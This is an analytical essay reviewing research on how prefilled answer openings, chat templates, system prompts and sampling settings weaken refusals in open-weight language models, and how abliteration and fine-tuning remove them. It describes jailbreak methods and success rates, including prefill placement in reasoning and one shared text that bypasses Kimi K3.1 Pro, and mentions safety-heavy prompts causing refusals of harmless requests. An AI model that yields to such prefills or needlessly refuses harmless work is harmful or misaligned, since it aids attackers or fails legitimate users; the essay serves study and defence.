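Models that refuse almost every harmful request have helped with almost all of them once a user prefilled the first words of the answer. A developer who tests only the default configuration could allow a margin for a change of a point or two in the refusal rate, but no reasonable margin would cover the effect of prefilling. Researchers have found smaller effects for system prompts and decoding settings, and have had trouble measuring the effect of the chat template.

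### Refusal as a matter of probability

At each step the model computes the probability of the next token, given everything already in the sequence. Let *x* stand for all that comes before the answer (the template's markers, the system prompt and the request) and *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁ for the answer so far. The model then computes:

*P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The weights fix how the model turns a sequence into probabilities, but the person running the model decides what the sequence contains. A new template or system prompt changes the input, a prefill fixes the first few tokens of the answer, and decoding settings act on the probabilities after the model has computed them. The same weights can therefore produce refusals reliably after one sequence and hardly ever after another that differs by a few words.

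Safety training seems to mainly shape the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and co-authors found in 2025 work cited in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this *shallow alignment*, where alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Developers train the model on harmful requests followed by refusals, so it learns to open with a refusal, and an answer that opens that way will nearly always continue that way. The model presumably gets much less practice at breaking off an answer that has already started to help.

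The consequences are easier to see if we split the probability of a refusal into two parts:

*P*(refusal) = *P*(refusing opening) × *P*(refusal | refusing opening) + *P*(helpful opening) × *P*(refusal | helpful opening)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and always carries it through. When it opens helpfully, it still goes on to refuse 10% of the time. It then refuses 98.2% of requests by default, but only 10% when a user prefills a helpful opening. More training might raise the 98% to 99.9% without changing the 10%. That would improve the developer's default score but not the refusal rate with a prefill.

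Software by Howard and colleagues relies on the same regularity. It lets the model begin its most likely answer and can usually detect from a few tokens whether that answer will be a refusal. This would not work if refusals began at unpredictable points.

### Prefill

Prefills test the account directly, because the user writes the opening of the model's answer, which the training was meant to control. Struppek and colleagues, at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They generally kept each model's default decoding settings, so the prefill was the main change. An attempt counted as a success only if one classifier model rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness and another labelled it "harmful". Neither classifier saw the prefill.

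Some models hardly needed a prefill to give harmful help. When the researchers sent each plain request 115 times, an updated DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once for 83% of the requests, and most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also did badly. The prefill results for these models mostly confirm this weakness. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next are more informative because those models refused most consistently.

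With the single most effective kind of opening, the harmful-compliance rate was 74% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and over 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-Next. When a request counted if any of the 23 kinds of opening worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The choice of measure can matter, since GLM-4.7's rate was about a quarter lower on the first measure than on the second.

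The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, held up better than the rest. The best general-purpose opening succeeded on about 32% of requests, and all the openings together succeeded on 75%. Openings tailored to this model raised the single-configuration figure to 54.8%, and a further variation raised it to 83.8%. Writing out its reasoning can't fully explain its resistance, because Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 do the same and did not hold up.

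For models that reason before answering, refusals also depend on where the prefill goes. gpt-oss-120b mostly rejected openings inserted into its reasoning, and the attack success rate was 25% even with every kind of opening available. Placing the opening at a different point in the output raised the rate to at least 99%. A tester who tried only the first placement would have reported that the model was robust.

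Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the material was typically well organized, often as instructions or working code. This is the right way to count for open weights, because anyone running the model can read its reasoning, even though an application that shows only final answers would hide it from customers. The pattern also fits the idea of shallow alignment, because the refusal appears where the final answer begins, however much harmful text comes before it.

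Larger models were generally no safer. In most families with several sizes, the rate with all openings available was about the same for the small and large versions. In one Qwen3 series, the larger models were easier to get past. Larger models usually have more knowledge, so a developer who scales up a model without changing its refusal training may add capability without fixing this weakness.

Getting past refusals might matter less if the method also damaged the answers, so the researchers prefilled the openings of models' answers to harmless problems. Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Its score fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points with nearly every kind of general-purpose opening, because the openings that got past its refusals also cut its reasoning short. An opening tailored to the model avoided most of this damage, lowering its score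 by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing with most openings. The researchers also point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning.

The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They expect most to be, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but a confident answer about a nerve agent can meet two classifiers' criteria and still be wrong. The requests were also fairly general, and none required specialist troubleshooting that would distinguish a useful assistant from a fluent one. These rates therefore measure how willing the models are to answer much better than they measure how dangerous the answers are.

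The researchers ran some of the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, as compressed copies that store each weight with less precision. Compression may have shifted the rates somewhat, although many people who run models themselves also use compressed copies. The size of the request set is a minor concern here. Each of the 179 requests accounts for about 0.6 of a percentage point, which matters when comparing two models a few points apart but hardly at all when a rate goes from very low to very high.

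People who publish attacks also have a reason to present striking numbers. The repeated plain requests and strict scoring reduce the risk of exaggeration. A manual check found a few wrong verdicts in both directions, but the researchers do not think these affect the overall pattern.

The clearest contrast comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. That is the highest figure, so the typical one may be lower. Repeated attempts could not plausibly account for the increase. If a model complied 0.3% of the time on each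 independent attempt, it would take about 1,700 attempts per request to reach 99.4%.

This result covers only one configuration, because the same text was used for every request. It shows what an unskilled person could get by copying that text from someone else. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had also filtered cyber-related data out of the model's training. The filtering may limit how good the model's help is, but it evidently did not make the model refuse. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 50-model study, so the two results are not independent, and a replication by another group would be useful.

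### Chat template

Comparing a model's answers with and without its template can give a misleading measure of the template's effect. *ASCII Attack* (2026) reports a test of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on 640 cases, each run both ways. Without the template, the model's output degenerated, and the classifiers meant to detect harmful answers scored the broken text as unsafe.

Another common method is to search the answers for typical refusal phrases. It gave an apparent effect of 52.5 percentage points, three to six times as large as the effects based on the classifiers' judgments. Broken text contains no such phrases, so the search counts it as compliance. The researchers concluded that they could not estimate the template's effect from their data, and they advise anyone who removes a template to screen out broken output before scoring the rest.

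The same caution applies to older experiments that removed the template and reported a jump in "non-refusals", which may reflect little more than damage to the model. This is less of a worry for prefills, because the judges in the 50-model study counted only responses that gave substantive help, and the models could still solve harmless problems.

When the model does keep working, harmful answers can become more or less common. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two small open-weight models with and without their templates. Applying the template lowered the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it for Qwen3-4B. Both changes held for ordinary and unfinished requests. The Llama result agrees with the earlier finding, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that models refused less often under an incomplete template.

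The Qwen result is harder to explain if the template serves mainly as a cue for refusing. One possible reason is that the template also helps the model answer, so without it the model gives worse answers to harmful questions and looks safer. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that the official template is the safest, and testing only the default would not show whether another setting is safer.

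### System prompt

Most people change a system prompt to get a shop assistant, a tutor or a cautious helpdesk, not to remove refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the effect of ordinary instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each family at three levels of precision and in three wordings, then sent identical requests under every prompt to 13 models. The ten open-weight models received 850 safe and unsafe requests, but the three hosted models received only 28 to 30 because of the cost.

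A prompt that produces more refusals could be helping the model to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, or it could simply be making the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. Then:

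*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The prompts mostly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 when they told the model to answer and 0.302 when they told it to refuse. It was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the average, those values imply that a model would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones when told to answer, and 82% and 7% when told to refuse. More precise instructions also made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving *d*′.

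An eight-point change in refusals of unsafe requests is small compared with the prefill results, but these prompts are all fairly responsible, and even those that encouraged answering asked for direct answers only when safe. The figures show the variation a developer should expect among well-meaning application builders, but not how much a permissive prompt could change refusals. SentinelLABS and Censys found permissive prompts on some publicly reachable machines.

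*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports preliminary experiments with prompts ranging from putting helpfulness first to an extreme emphasis on safety. Changing the prompt alone substantially changed the refusal rate. Safety-heavy prompts made the models reject more harmless requests, but even these prompts did not produce refusals every time.

Gupta and Tanwisuth used another language model to sort each answer into categories such as refusal, compliance and safe help. One person checked 105 answers from the hosted models and agreed with the sorting model on 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. The refusal rates of 74% and 82% count only outright refusals, so a model that responds to a question about poison by suggesting a poison hotline counts as not refusing. The rate of harmful compliance would therefore be lower than the remaining 26% and 18%. A consistent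 bias in the sorting model would distort the refusal rates themselves more than the differences between prompts.

### Decoding settings

Howard and colleagues cite an early study by Huang and colleagues (2024), which found that varying decoding settings such as temperature was enough to substantially increase harmful answers from open models. The newer experiments show a weaker effect on a single answer and a larger one on repeated attempts.

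Howard and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on 2,650 requests. They first recorded which requests each model refused when the software always picked the most likely token. Then they drew ten answers per request at a high temperature, with rules that kept the text coherent. On average, any one of these answers was still a refusal for 91.9% of the requests first refused (84.0% to 97.9% across models). But at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model.

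If lapses were equally likely on every request, a survival rate of 91.9% would mean that about 57% of requests had at least one lapse in ten responses. The measured shares are much lower, which suggests that lapses cluster on particular requests and that the model refuses the others quite firmly. Part of the gap arises because the survival rate counts incoherent text as a lost refusal, while the measured shares include only coherent non-refusals.

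These numbers don't measure how often models comply with harmful requests either. About half the requests were ones a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, which is enough to identify a refusal but often too short to judge whether the model helped with the request.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 clearly harmful requests to four open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 and with five random seeds (numbers that start the software's random choices). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

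| Model | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the labels should not change. Larsen attributes the observed changes to small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge, so the first column is a rough measure of noise. Using a different judge model also raised the share for Llama 3.1 8B across all configurations from 27.3% to 32%.

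A changed label also doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous answer, because moving from refusal to partial help counts as a change. Requests about copyrighted text were the least stable, with 89.3% falling below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Inconsistent responses to requests for song lyrics are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request for a weapon.

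Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may have been less coherent, so fewer gave real help. In these tests, a higher temperature made the labels less predictable but did not make the models more compliant on average. Someone who asks repeatedly can still benefit from the unpredictability, and the number of attempts may then matter as much as the temperature.

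The shallow-alignment account would lead us to expect this. A high temperature makes a helpful opening more likely, while a prefill makes it certain. It is less clear what happens when a user changes several settings together, because these studies mostly vary one at a time. Struppek and colleagues leave the combination of prefills with altered requests to future work. A permissive system prompt might add to the effect of a prefill, or it might make no difference once the opening is in place. The answer hardly matters for models where a prefill alone already gets help with nearly every request. It matters most for a model like Qwen3-Next Thinking, whose partial resistance to one kind of change might not hold if a user makes two.

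## What security engineering says about software in the user's hands

Long before anyone released a language model, security engineers learned not to rely on a check that runs on a machine controlled by the person it is meant to restrain. The refusals in an open-weight model are such a check, although they differ from older examples in important ways.

### Checks that run on the customer's machine

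Suppose a web shop sells a camera for £400. The customer's browser (the *client*) shows the shop's page, adds up the basket and sends an order with the product, quantity and price to the shop's computer (the *server*). Before the order goes out, a script in the page checks that the price matches the catalogue. This works for nearly all customers, but the customer controls the browser and can edit the script or send an order without using the page. If the server charges whatever price it receives, a customer can buy the camera for £4.

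To fix this, the server can ignore the price in the order, look up the product in its own database and charge £400. The customer can still change anything in the browser, but the changes no longer affect the price.

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general mistake of letting a client carry out the checks that protect a server. MITRE advises developers to repeat every check on the server, because an attacker can change the values after the client has checked them or remove the check from the client.

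Programmers still make this mistake often. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public database of software flaws, lists 285 vulnerabilities of this type. One of them, in a website plug-in that let visitors win prizes, is nearly the same as the camera example. The server accepted the visitor's own choice of prize, so anyone could win the most valuable one every time. The mistake also occurs where more is at stake, as in the kind of industrial control equipment that power and water companies use. MITRE cites a 2022 study of ten makers of such equipment, several of which relied on the client to verify who was giving the commands.

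MITRE still considers client-side checks useful. They help honest users correct mistakes. They can also reveal an attack, because if the server receives an order the client should have blocked, that suggests tampering.

With released weights, the template, the trained refusals and any companion filter all run on the user's machine. Prefilling an answer is like submitting an order without using the shop's web page, since the user supplies text that the model would otherwise have produced. A refusal can still warn a well-meaning user that a request is dangerous, but no server detects when someone bypasses it.

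### What an opponent may know and change

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and that an army should be able to lose it to the enemy without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices, which too many people handle for anyone to keep them secret through a war. Only the key should be secret, and the correspondents should be able to change it at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

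A developer who follows Kerckhoffs's rule would assume that users know the chat template, how the refusals work and which openings defeat them. If a model's refusals hold only until someone finds the right opening, they depend on the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs rejected. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same advice for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), adding that it is unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret.

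Another of their principles, *complete mediation*, requires a system to check authority every time anyone tries to reach a protected object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

Released weights do badly by this standard. The chat template marks who is speaking, but whoever runs the model can write those markers, so they don't identify anyone. Refusal training also seems to work mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so it may do little to stop a harmful answer that has already begun.

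Saltzer and Schroeder use a simple computer that runs several programs to show what a check needs. A register holds the limits of the memory the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory request against those limits. They point out that if any program could load any value into the register, there would be no protection, so the computer lets only one trusted program, the supervisor, change it. On a private machine, the user also controls the supervisor.

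Actual systems often fall short of these principles. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, concluded that some, such as giving each program only the access it needs, had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Complete mediation is still a good way to find weaknesses in a design, but it would be unfair to criticize AI developers alone for falling short of it.

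### Copy protection, game cheats and hidden keys

Software companies and film studios have tried to enforce rules on their customers' machines anyway. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed until then. These systems usually tied a program to one computer by checking a hardware number or a plug-in device. The researchers' pessimism carries some weight because they worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in copy protection.

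Biddle and colleagues used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for systems in which one person's success lets everybody else succeed too. Their main example was the scrambling system on DVDs. Once someone had worked out how to undo it, the code spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools. After that, people could copy DVDs without the original skill. The short text that got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals is similar, because the same text worked on nearly every request.

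The entertainment industry also considered installing detectors that would make computers refuse to play unauthorized copies. Biddle and colleagues thought a software detector would be almost pointless, because users could replace it with other software. The same is true of the filters that some developers publish alongside their weights.

They also objected on commercial grounds that a device with a detector is less useful to its buyer than a competing device without one. This applies less to language models because some buyers, such as schools, may choose a model for its filter, although a fraudster has no use for one.

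Online games have done somewhat better because part of the game runs on a server that players do not control. The player's computer draws the scene and sends the player's moves, and the server can reject an impossible move, such as a jump across the map. The server can also withhold the position of an opponent behind a wall, so altered software on the player's machine cannot reveal it. Programs that aim on the player's behalf are harder to stop because their moves look like those of a very good player. Companies therefore install anti-cheat software on players' machines, cheat makers try to evade it, and companies respond with updates and bans.

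*White-box cryptography* is meant to hide a secret key inside a program, so that the owner of a machine can run the program but can't read the key. Researchers published a design for the standard cipher AES in 2002, and two years later another group showed how to extract the key. An attacker may not need the key, because running a copy of the whole program often gives the same results.

The table shows how each of these compares with released weights.

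| | What the company wants to enforce | What defeats it | Counterpart in released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop without a server check | The correct price | An order sent without the shop's page | A prefill that replaces the model's own opening |
| Copy protection | One copy on one computer | A patched program that others can copy | A shared configuration or an altered model |
| Online game | Fair play | Cheats that the server can't distinguish from skill | Filters and system prompts, with no server to back them up |
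| White-box cryptography | A secret key | Extracting the key or copying the whole program | Dangerous knowledge that the model can use |

### Where the comparison fails

The web shop can fix its mistake because it has a server. A request to a model on a private machine never reaches the developer, so the developer can't follow MITRE's advice to repeat the check elsewhere. MITRE's definition also doesn't strictly apply, since it concerns attacks on a server, while the victim of a fraudulent letter is the person who receives it. The rule about clients still helps explain why refusals fail. A shop that could check prices only in the browser could still do business, but it couldn't honestly claim that every customer pays the full price.

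Released weights also have no equivalent of Kerckhoffs's secret key, which an interceptor would need to read an enciphered message. Someone who downloads a model has everything needed to use its abilities, including harmful ones. The developer can't hold back the part that writes malware, because the model needs many of the same weights to write ordinary code. Unlike a key, an ability can't be changed after it leaks, so the developer would have to keep it out of the model in the first place.

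In another respect, the comparison is too harsh on refusals. The shop's price check is useless against a customer who bypasses the page, but refusals can survive some changes of settings, as those of Qwen3-Next Thinking partly did. A mechanism that sometimes fails may still deter people if it takes enough effort to get around.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get around a protection the *work factor* and compare it with the attacker's resources. Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who typed one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tried a million a second would need less than half a second.

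The work factor of a refusal also depends on where the model runs. Suppose that a model complies with a harmful request 0.3% of the time, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with direct requests, and that each attempt is independent. A user would need about 333 attempts on average to get help once. On a private machine that produced an answer every ten seconds, this would take just under an hour. A hosted service that closed the account after 20 attempts would give the user about a 6% chance of success. Real users could open new accounts, and some requests would take far more attempts than others, so these numbers are only illustrative.

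Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the work factor is often impossible to calculate, because attackers may find an indirect route instead of trying every possibility. Prefilling is such a route, so the hour in the example is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need.

Developers also can't patch copies that other people hold. Biddle and colleagues describe satellite television systems that changed their keys every few seconds to limit the damage from a leak. A game company can refuse connections from old versions of its software. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the safety training of language models to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer respond to an attacker who keeps the old copy.

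### When a delay is worth having

Copy protection that eventually fails can still be worth buying. Biddle and colleagues note that DVDs were a huge commercial success even though people had broken their protection. Better evidence comes from Denuvo, a system that protects computer games. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, compared the revenues of 86 games that used it. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, publishers lost about 20% of revenue when someone broke the protection in the first week, and about 5% when someone broke it after six weeks. TechSpot reports that the loss was essentially zero if the protection lasted at least 12 weeks. Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense for products that sell mostly around their launch.

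A delay may not be worth as much for a model's refusals. The harm a model can do doesn't fade after 12 weeks, although it matters less once better models are available. Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument from officers who thought a cipher needed to resist the enemy for only three or four hours, because most orders were worthless after that. He replied that some messages stay sensitive much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him, and that an enemy who had worked out one message could immediately read every later message in the same key.

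Delay would help more where defenders can use the time, for example to repair software flaws before criminals use a model to find them. But refusals may not delay attackers for long. The openings that Struppek and colleagues tested worked on many models from different developers, so an attacker may have a working method on the day a new model comes out.

How quickly a method spreads also matters. Biddle and colleagues argued that even weak protection works well when people share files only within small, isolated groups, and that strong protection fails if copies reach everyone instantly. By this reasoning, removing altered models from popular download sites could help even though copies survive elsewhere. Removal would do less against a successful opening, because a few lines of text are much easier to share than a model of many gigabytes.

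### Putting a server or a locked chip back

A developer could restore some control through *split deployment*, releasing part of the network and keeping the rest on its own server. A language model calculates in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. For every token, the user's machine would compute some layers and send the results to the server, which would compute the others. The developer could then limit requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

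If the server processed whatever numbers arrived, a prefill would work as well as before, so the developer would still have to examine the requests. Users might also train replacements for the missing layers. Withholding more layers would make this harder, but would bring the arrangement closer to an ordinary hosted service.

*Hardware locking* uses a protected processor. MITRE recommends integrity checks and strong authentication when a server has to trust a client, and hardware locking is a fairly strong version of that advice. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form. A processor with a built-in secret proves to the developer that it is running approved software, then receives the key and decrypts the weights in memory that the owner can't read. The approved software could require the official template, run a filter and reject prefills.

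However, the owner still physically possesses the processor, and researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware several times. One successful extraction would produce an ordinary file of weights that runs anywhere, another case of "break once, break everywhere". Biddle and colleagues expected copy detectors in hardware to become useless within days of release, because keys would leak and consumers would not keep replacing their equipment. They were writing about the audio and video cards of 2002, so their estimate may be too pessimistic for processors that manufacturers can update.

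*Encrypted inference* relies on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. It usually protects the user, who sends an encrypted question to a host and gets back an encrypted answer, neither of which the host can read. This would make filtering harder. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and let users do the calculation. The answer would also be encrypted, and in the standard schemes the key that decrypts it also decrypts the weights. The developer would therefore have to decrypt every answer on its own server or give the weights away. For large models, the calculation is also much slower than unencrypted inference.

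In all these arrangements, the user needs a server or a locked processor that the developer can control, so the result is no longer an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and it loses some of the benefits of openness. Casper and colleagues attribute open models' main benefits to use without central control, and point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The study of prefills across 50 models also depended on researchers being able to change the settings.

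Split deployment or hardware locking could still be the first stage of a gradual release. But any safety claim that relied on the server or the chip would no longer hold once the developer released the full weights.

### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Some critics think this attention to the model is misplaced. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may just tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse ordinary emails, including harmless marketing.

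This is a problem for the configuration claim as well as the default claim. Testers measure harmful compliance on requests they can recognize as harmful. A model could refuse all of them in every configuration and still write emails for a phishing campaign if the user asked for ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

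In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover makes a similar case with an application that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable its model, the application can't do much damage because its engineer has limited the output. This is a good argument for testing whole applications, but it doesn't help much with released weights, since someone who downloads them can run the model without the application.

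Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say they are not arguing that aligning models is useless.

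A request for complete instructions to make a nerve agent is another case where the context hardly matters. Their March 2024 argument about biological weapons is less convincing today. They argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work, most of which involves ordinary biology questions. Whether this still holds depends on how much current models can help with that work.

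Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also leaves open-weight models with fewer defences than hosted ones. They think it is much easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack itself. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This rule would cover companies that host open-weight models for others, but not someone running a copy at home.

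## Whether resistance to changed settings matters when refusals can be removed from the weights

Someone who runs a model at home can remove its refusals instead of working around them. *Weight-level removal* changes the model's parameters so that it no longer refuses, whatever its template or system prompt. If removal is easy enough, a developer may gain little by making refusals hold up under every prefill, because the people it was worried about will use modified weights. Whether resistance to changed settings matters depends on what removal requires and who has to do it.

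### What removal costs

People remove refusals mainly by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or by editing the weights directly, without any training. The second method is called *abliteration*, and people who publish models altered this way usually say so in the title.

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool and no specialist hardware to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in less than ten minutes. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had declined to discuss, according to the newspaper's account in the Irish Times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The tool's developer told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

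Fine-tuning costs only a little more. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, cites earlier research in which less than $200 of training on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%.

Removing refusals seems to work as well on cautious models as on lax ones. Alice, an AI security company, altered six models in tests with the Financial Times and sent 110 dangerous requests to the original and altered versions of each. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. One of the originals, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, had refused every request, and its altered version refused none. Orr, a co-founder of Alice, concludes that the strength of a model's original refusal training seems to make no difference. Six models is a small sample, and Alice sells protection against dangerous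 AI, so results from groups without a commercial interest would be helpful.

Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI removed refusals from two families of models by both methods. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Scores on the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge hardly changed. In the Llama family, they ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals. A larger model can therefore provide more dangerous knowledge once its refusals are removed, but its default refusal rate doesn't show this. Both families had fairly ordinary refusal training, so the results don't cover models trained specifically to resist alteration.

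Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, and its own tests support this. In July 2026, its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reported on 27 models, two of which other people had already altered. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. In a larger round in October, all 13 altered models failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026).

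CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of all the models failed the demanding October standard, under which a model failed if it gave one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The scores are more informative than the pass-or-fail results. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its released form and about 3 with its refusals removed.

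Firms can also weaken refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals, so a company that trains a model on its own customer emails may undo some of the model's safety training.

### How many altered copies there are

Estimates of the number of altered models range from a few thousand to nearly thirty thousand. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, puts the number of directly edited models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, as finding that these now outnumber models altered in other ways. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) trained software to spot altered models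 from their links to other models and datasets.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 | Models altered with one free tool, by its maker's count | The Irish Times |
| Over 6,000 | Directly edited models on Hugging Face, 2026 | WXXI News |
| 8,608 | Repositories on Hugging Face found by keyword, 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| Over 11,000 | Uncensored models found by software, 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
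| Over 29,000 | Repositories on Hugging Face advertising models as uncensored, September 2026 | CBS News |

These figures measure different things. People often publish the same altered model in several repositories (download pages) in different compressed forms, so the largest figure probably overstates the number of distinct models. The keyword search also included terms for role-play, so it will have counted some models that nobody altered for harmful purposes. The tenfold growth since 2024 is better evidence than any single total because it compares counts made the same way.

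The published copies also vary in quality. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of them and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. That average is lower than the rates Alice got from models it had altered itself, perhaps because some of the people who publish altered models are less skilled at altering them.

Models made with the free tool are easy to get. The tool's maker says they have been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. He is the only source for that figure, and it doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, because Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone sets up the same model on a new machine. Hugging Face also hides the figures for some repositories.

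### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would like to make refusals harder to remove. One kind of *tamper-resistant training* simulates removal attempts and rewards the model for keeping its refusals. Casper and colleagues review the results of this and many other kinds. Ordinary refusal training fails within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. People who design defences often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

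Part of that difference may come from the units, because one training step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples a step, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. Either way, an attacker can run several hundred steps quickly on rented hardware, since even thousands may take only minutes.

Casper and colleagues identify two further problems. Researchers who train a model against simulated tampering have each used a narrow range of attacks, and a defence that survives one kind of tampering can fail against another. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer could accept that damage, but its customers can choose a competitor's model without it.

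### The cheaper route

A sceptic can now make a simple argument. A person who wants harmful help from an open-weight model can change its settings or change its weights, and will take whichever costs less:

Cost of misuse = min(cost by settings, cost by weights)

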